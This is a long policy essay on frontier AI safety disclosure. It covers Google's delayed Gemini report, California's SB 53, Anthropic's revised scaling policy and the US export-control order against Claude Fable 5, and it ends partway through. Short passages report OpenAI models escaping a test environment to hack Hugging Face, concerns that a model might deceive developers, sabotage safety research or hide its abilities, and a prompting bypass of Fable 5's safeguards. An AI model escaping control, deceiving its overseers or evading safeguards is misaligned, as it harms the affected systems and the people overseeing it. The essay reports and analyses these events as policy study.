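| White House: include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model | Gave a brief section on safety at first, and details of specific tests on 28 April |
| Seoul, paragraph I: assess risks, "including before deploying that model or system" | Said it had tested the model before release, but published no results at the time |
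| Seoul, paragraph VIII: explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks | Did not answer reporters' questions in April, and gave details in August |

The White House promise covered only models more powerful than any already released. Google's benchmark claims suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro met this condition, and Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, thought it almost certainly did.

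In Google's defence, neither document sets a deadline for the report. The introduction to the White House text says that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them to the public, and that this duty includes publishing test results. This suggests that the report is due at launch, but that is only an inference. The charge that Google published too late therefore rests more on the purpose of the promise than on its wording.

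The critics had a better case under paragraph VIII. The words "if at all" meant that a company that had used no outside testers could have kept the promise by saying so. Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model, and Google did not address the question in its reply. But Google had no clear duty to give the British institute the model before launch, because the Seoul text calls for outside evaluation "as appropriate" and gives special weight to a company's home government, which for Google is the American one.

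### An "experimental" release

On 2 April Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, explained the delay to TechCrunch, in remarks that TIME later reported. She said this was an "experimental" release, in which Google makes a model available in a limited way and uses feedback to improve it before the full launch. She said Google would publish the model card at the full launch.

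This argument has some merit, because a report on an unfinished model soon goes out of date and a launch-day deadline may lead testers to rush. But the release was hardly limited. Days before Doshi spoke, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, because it wanted to get the model to more people "asap".

Google then published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. In it, the company promised one detailed technical report for each family of models, once the 2.5 series became generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or now withheld results until a model's full launch (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He also worried that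 one report per family would leave out versions adapted for tasks such as cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific tests, which had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. A longer report came out in late June. By Google's own account, the model had been safe enough to release, but the reports did not establish whether Google knew this on 25 March.

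Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, and it published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by the end of August. Google was therefore not unusually secretive, and its rivals' conduct supports Bankston's conclusion that legislators would have to make the promises enforceable.

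### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025 a campaign group published PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI division. It lists 63 signatories from the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures, although press reports gave the number as 60. They called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and asked Google for three things:

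- a definition of "deployment" that includes any model the public can use
- a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models
- the names of the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with the dates of their tests

PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies' conduct but had chosen Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

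Google did tell TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that UK AISI had received it only after the March release. In a statement quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), Google had described UK AISI's checks as part of its "development process". That makes sense only if Google was still developing the model while the public used it.

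Google did not admit a breach, and its reply to the press gave no timetable or new definition of deployment. The signatories had little to bargain with. A minister had promised in 2024 to "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but according to reports the following February, the minister's government had delayed its plans to regulate AI.

Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro sooner. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card 18 November 2025, the day the model launched. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complained on his blog that Google still did not name the outside testers. The letter may have contributed to the earlier publication, but by then California had also passed a law that would soon require a report at launch.

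### California makes the report compulsory

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the law, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The bill had already passed a committee in the week of Google's release, so the Gemini dispute did not start it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) names no company, but it gives a reason that fits the dispute well: "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

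The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million:

- They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.
- They must publish a report before or at the launch of a new model, summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outsiders took part in it.
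- They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- They must regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

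If Gemini 2.5 Pro had been released under this law and was large enough to be covered, Google could not lawfully have waited 22 days. The label "experimental" would probably not have helped. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google did want feedback, but a company would struggle to call evaluation its main purpose when it gives a model to hundreds of millions of people so that they can have it "asap". A smaller trial, such as Microsoft's test of the Bing chatbot in India, might still fall within the exception. The law also does not fully meet the parliamentarians' third demand, since a developer need not name its outside testers or say when they did the work.

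### Protection for employees

SB 53 also grants part of what "A Right to Warn" requested in 2024. A developer may not punish an employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the matter.

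Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous disclosures. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share the disclosures at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those the employee accuses. This would have given OpenAI's directors in 2023 a source of information that did not depend on Altman. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

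The protection has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, although other staff keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. It also excludes employees who go to a newspaper, so it falls short of the protection proposed in the 2024 letter.

### Duties to explain and powers to stop

SB 53 does not let officials delay a launch or withdraw a model. Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and the penalty cannot exceed $1 million per violation. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that would have required safety tests before some releases. OpenAI and other large companies had opposed that bill.

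New York and Illinois have since passed versions with stronger requirements, and OpenAI backed both, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. These rules make it harder for a developer to hide a problem, but reporting and audit requirements alone do not keep a model off the market.

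Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It made its first requests for information that August. A company that receives one must respond but can keep selling its model in the meantime.

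The American government held up releases in June 2026 through export controls on Fable 5 and a request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6, not through a disclosure law.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model OpenAI released in February 2026, lacked required safeguards. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks, although the company acknowledges in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

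OpenAI did add safeguards against misuse. Its *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using automated monitors that send suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. The Midas Project was instead concerned that the model itself might deceive its developers, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The group said OpenAI's framework required specific safeguards against such behavior for any model rated High in cyber, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

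OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and expert judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

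The two sides disagreed about what the model could do and what the rule meant. OpenAI called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. But it published the card with the model, so outsiders had no chance to dispute its reading before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the original wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

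Neither critic was neutral. OpenAI had subpoenaed supporters of SB 53, including people at Encode and the Midas Project. The Decoder reports that they saw this as intimidation, while OpenAI said it was preserving evidence for its case against Elon Musk. Their conflict with OpenAI doesn't affect the argument about the wording, which anyone can check.

OpenAI could have avoided much of the problem by amending its framework before the launch. SB 53 would then have given it 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons, so it could have released the model under a looser rule that the public had not yet seen. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the law's requirements as "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

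The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine or lawsuit over the release has become public, which could mean that officials accepted OpenAI's reading, are still investigating, or never looked into it.

### An attack before any release

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules. The statute's definitions help explain why. Most kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

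OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, although it had supported the bill only after Newsom signed it. Calvin welcomed the specific request, because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to many policymakers. Politico reported that, with the legislative session almost over, it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

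Other officials turned to older laws. On 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, and that its products might pose an imminent risk of harm. The coalition included 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. These statutes can apply whether or not a company has launched a model or followed its framework, so they may cover conduct that the new AI laws miss.

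### The five questions put to a disclosure law

SB 53 requires developers to set criteria in advance but lets them choose what those criteria are. This still improves on a voluntary promise, because a company can now be fined for ignoring its own thresholds. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows why precise wording matters, since a company that can decide on launch day what an ambiguous threshold means has not really fixed the criterion in advance.

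The law helps most by requiring developers to publish their reasons. A developer can no longer wait until after launch to finish its safety report, although the report need only summarise its assessments and can redact trade secrets. The Midas Project could make a detailed accusation because it could compare OpenAI's framework with its system card.

The law requires a developer to give the public a way to contact it, but only employees who use the internal channel are entitled to updates on what it does with their concerns. The developer can publish its report at the same time as the model, so outsiders may have no time to respond before the release. They might still get the developer to change the safeguards on a hosted model afterwards, but the law doesn't require it to consider their objections. Under the EU's rules, a critic who persuades the Commission could in principle get a model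 restricted.

It has not yet been tested whether disclosure laws bind a company when compliance is expensive. If the lab in the worked example had to wait three weeks under its own framework, waiting would cost it $30 million, while launching would risk a $1 million fine. Bad publicity or separate penalties for several violations would narrow the gap, but a company that cared only about the fine would launch. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a European fine of 3% would be $600 million, so waiting would be much cheaper.

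## Anthropic in 2026: a company that rewrites and applies its own release rules

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, more than two years before SB 53 required such documents. In February 2026 the company dropped the policy's central pledge, which was not to train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. That year it also held back one model because of its hacking ability and delayed training another, although no published rule clearly required either decision.

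### What the earlier policy promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version before the change. It matched levels of dangerous ability with safeguards, which Anthropic grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every model had to meet at least ASL-2.

| If a model could... | Anthropic needed... |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse, and against theft of the weights by attackers other than states |
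| Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had yet to define |
| Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of models pursuing the wrong goals |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights from theft by states |

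If Anthropic's tests could not show that a model was well short of a threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it. In its announcement of the policy's next version, Anthropic (2026) reports that it began applying ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and developed better classifiers to comply. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that the policy changed what Anthropic did, at a cost the company called reasonable.

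Anthropic had left the higher levels largely blank, planning to define them once it knew more about the models they would cover. It had also loosened the policy before. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company dropped a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Reaching that level would now lead to more tests instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. Anthropic explained that the abilities it originally had in mind did not justify ASL-3.

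### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not cause a catastrophe with the model or its stolen weights. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its AI development, and publish its findings. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

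Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are all careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match their precautions.

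Neither promise covers a close race against at least one careless competitor. Keeping the old pledge would have hurt Anthropic most in such a race, and the company thinks pausing alone would also do the least good there.

In exchange, the new version requires Anthropic to disclose more. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that assesses the danger its models pose and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that danger. It must admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as risky. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but calls the goals "not hard commitments".

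The revision also replaced lists of required controls with a demand for a "strong argument" that a model is safe. Such lists can go out of date or miss the real danger. But Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and under its policy, its own executives decide whether the argument is strong enough.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

Anthropic's main argument is that the public cares about the total risk from AI, not one company's share. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer research the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

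The argument depends on how the careful company affects the others. Suppose its models add a 1% chance of catastrophe and a careless rival's add 5%. If the careful company stops and the rival doesn't change, the total risk falls from about 6% to 5%. Continuing is safer only if the company's example, research or lobbying cuts the rival's risk by more than one percentage point. If its presence makes the rival rush, continuing is even more dangerous.

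Amodei believes in the first effect, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic's practices can spread through recruiting, but argues that the company also draws its rivals into a race for more powerful systems. He considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doubts that spreading them makes up for the speed of that race. Neither the new policy nor its announcement estimates the size of either effect.

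Anthropic also said the thresholds had proved harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the uncertain results persuaded few people.

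Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible".

### Did the rule give way as it began to bind?

Critics can use much of the same explanation against Anthropic. The company kept its pledge while the safeguards were practical and changed it when it saw that the next ones might not be. It said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". The old pledge already required Anthropic not to train the model if nobody could build adequate safeguards. Critics add that risk reports and roadmaps inform the public about danger but do not stop a company from building and selling stronger models, which is what it most wants to do.

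*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might abandon key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post acknowledges that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", unable to change course later. This reply answers the charge of bad faith fairly well, but it also means that the pledge was always weaker than many people supposed, perhaps including some who joined Anthropic because of it.

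Anthropic could have done worse by defining ASL-4 so loosely that its models would pass, then claiming that the pledge was intact. It rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit, and changing the rule openly made criticism easier. The timing still supports the critics, since the company loosened the rule after learning how burdensome it might be but before it had to comply. Its argument about competitors may be sound, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the pledge.

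### Who could approve the change, and who could contest it

Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The directors approve them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors but cannot veto the changes. Anthropic says these arrangements are similar to the previous ones.

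Outsiders have no formal role. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy by the day it takes effect, so critics may not see a change until it is in force. The 2025 version gave an email address for suggestions but did not promise a reply. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and still describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

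The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They need approval from both the directors and the trust if they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. This is a useful check on the excuse most likely to tempt a company racing its competitors, though none of the people applying it represent the public.

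Version 3.0 requires outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge it. At least one independent reviewer must then receive a nearly complete copy. The reviewer can publish disagreements and must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. But the company chooses the reviewers and decides whether a model is highly capable, and its executives approve the report before the reviewer comments. In February, Anthropic said none of its current models required such a review, though it was running trials.

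Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and by 8 July the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to how the company reviews its risk reports. Frequent revision may reflect rapid learning, but it also makes it hard to hold the company to any one version, even though Anthropic publishes a change log.

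### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to partners in its Project Glasswing programme. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic wanted organisations that maintain important systems to use the model to repair flaws in those systems before attackers could get a similar tool.

Tests by UK AISI gave some independent support to this concern. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts the estimate is rough, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker can try more than once. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of at least one success. A real company's security staff might notice the first failure and block further attempts, so the simulated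 results do not apply directly to a defended network.

The restriction raised the question of who should get a head start. Anthropic chose the partners, and companies and foreign governments left out of the programme faced the same flaws without the same help in finding them. Admitting more defenders would have spread that help but increased the chance of a leak or misuse. Critics of GPT-2 objected in 2019 that calling a model too dangerous to release is good advertising. The same charge is less convincing for Mythos, because the British tests had measured the ability in question independently of the company.

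The Responsible Scaling Policy offered little guidance on cyberattacks. In 2025 it listed them as an area to investigate, with no threshold, and said Anthropic would consider phased releases for models with advanced hacking abilities. Version 3.0 had no threshold either. Anthropic therefore used the idea of phased release from its old policy, but had no published criterion for which model to restrict or when to end the restriction.

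Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said the company held Mythos back for four months. According to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei dated this from February to June and estimated that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic was thus holding Mythos back in the month it dropped its pledge. The old policy had no cyber threshold that Mythos could have crossed, so the overlap does not show that Anthropic changed the policy to release the model.

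Amodei cited the delay as evidence that Anthropic gives up commercial advantages for safety. Outsiders can confirm that the public had to wait, but only he and his colleagues know when the model would otherwise have been ready to sell. The US government soon ordered restrictions on Mythos's successor, which makes the voluntary delay harder to compare with what came next.

### The delay announced in November

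On 30 November Amodei announced limits on release, internal use and training. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required, according to the passage Johnson quotes. It had restricted employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It had also delayed the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January to protect the weights better and improve alignment, which broadly means making a model act in line with human intentions and values.

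Nolan reports that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The company may extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with the progress made by January.

Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. He put the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, so the delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of it. These figures assume that Anthropic does not make up the time later, as it might if its improved tools speed up training.

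The rise in Anthropic's shares that day is weak evidence of the cost. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt, and the company decides which work qualifies. Some research could fit both categories. Research on how to make a model follow instructions, for instance, could make it both safer and more useful. Amodei wants a law that would impose a longer waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, on significantly more powerful models.

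### Conviction, pressure and timing

Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay, but Anthropic was under pressure. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and that a few days earlier a coalition of critics had said Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Unconfirmed rumours that the company had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption also circulated just before the announcement.

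According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already disclosed in its investor prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had decided to delay pre-training a new model for more than a month. If so, the protest, the coalition's statement and the rumours came too late to have caused that decision, though they might have affected how prominently Amodei announced it. Earlier pressure, such as the public alarm after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, could still have played a part. The prospectus doesn't give a date for the limits on release and internal use.

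The prospectus is also the best public evidence that the delay was real. Because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, even the sceptical blogger believed that Anthropic had moved something. But nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule or could watch the training start. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It has since given outside evaluators access like an employee's, and they may be able to check such dates in future.

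Other critics accepted that the delay was real but thought it too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction. But he argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wanted an early pause in AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Checking whether Anthropic kept to its six weeks cannot settle this dispute over whether safety needs weeks or years.

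### A rule loosened and a cost accepted

Anyone can easily verify the February revision by comparing the old and new texts. The November delay involved a more obvious sacrifice, but most of the evidence for it remains inside the company.

| Question | February: dropping the pledge | November: delaying release and training |
|---|---|---|
| Were criteria set beforehand? | Partly. Earlier versions warned that rivals' conduct might lead Anthropic to revise its commitments | Not in a form outsiders could check. Anthropic judges whether its progress is satisfactory |
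| Were reasons published? | In detail, as the change took effect | In outline, after the decisions |
| Could those affected answer? | In public, with no formal consultation | In public, and through the outside evaluators |
| Could the answer change the decision? | Only if the directors agreed to another revision | Yes in principle, since Anthropic could extend the delay |
| Did the procedure bind the decider when that was costly? | No. Anthropic changed the pledge before the higher levels applied | Anthropic accepted a cost, but probably not because a rule required it |

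Version 3.0 would probably not have forced Anthropic to delay training in November. Amodei says American developers are seldom far apart, which makes a clear lead unlikely, and he was calling for laws partly because the industry's voluntary precautions were not enough. The delay therefore reflects well on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders that autumn, but much less on the policy. If those leaders change their minds, or shareholders replace them with people who put revenue first, the same policy would permit a launch.

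Before the possible extension in January, Anthropic could set a firmer test by publishing the results its classifiers and security must achieve and letting an evaluator report whether they have done so. If the results fell short and Anthropic kept waiting while a rival launched, outsiders would have evidence that it could follow one of its own rules under competitive pressure.

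## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: a release stopped by government order

Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. In June 2026 it released a related model, Claude Fable 5, for general use, and the US government forced it to withdraw the model within three days. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order stayed in force for 18 days. Most accounts of what happened inside the government come from unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic, who contradict each other on important points.

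### The launch on 9 June

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for such a model.

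Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", because a user who got slightly past the classifiers would reach only this harmless material. The company had also doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch.

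Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped to attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that officials had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of the president's new executive order on AI.

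### From Amazon's warning to the order

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities through prompting. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on conversations with more than half a dozen people involved, reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the findings.

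On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett (2026, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*) that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

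The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, to review the finding. The agency agreed that users could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 pm in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. Officials also told Cai and Haslett that they could not reach Amodei because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false".

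Amodei eventually spoke to senior officials in three calls. He argued that the bypass was specific and much less risky than a universal jailbreak. He asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Quartz (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that President Trump had personally authorised the restriction. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

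According to a US official cited in *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that is true, the government used a rule about foreigners to stop a release to Americans as well.

### How using a chatbot can count as an export

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The Commerce Department administers the controls on civilian technology that also has military uses. Because people can take knowledge home with them, the rules also cover some disclosures inside the United States. If an American engineer shows controlled designs to a foreign colleague in California, the law can treat this as an export to the colleague's home country, called a "deemed export".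 The rule does not apply to colleagues who are US permanent residents.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which requires a particular company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that new regulations usually involve. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the Commerce Department often sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China, but that the breadth of this one is unprecedented.

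Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited. One concerns technology that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The essay calls it odd that an order based partly on the first provision covered citizens of every foreign country, and notes that Lutnick did not name any military use.

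It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model. Weights fit the law best, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people the company needed to fix the fault. Answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might count as controlled technology, but that would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. Export controls have not traditionally covered access to software over the internet, but in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend them to remote access.

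The government could argue that access amounts to an export because a competitor can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument, because the deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled person can, with effort, reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

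The law gave Anthropic little procedural protection. The department had to inform the company of the licence requirement, but did not have to warn it first or publish its reasons. Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions and said they would last "until further notice", according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a licence. Export regulations let companies appeal to the department's under secretary for industry and security, Jeffrey Kessler, who had joined some of Friday's calls. The Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the statute courts usually use to review government agencies, although a challenger can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

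One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The California company, which makes software for lawyers, employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada and lost access to Fable 5. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic did not join the suit and instead thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

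### The government's case

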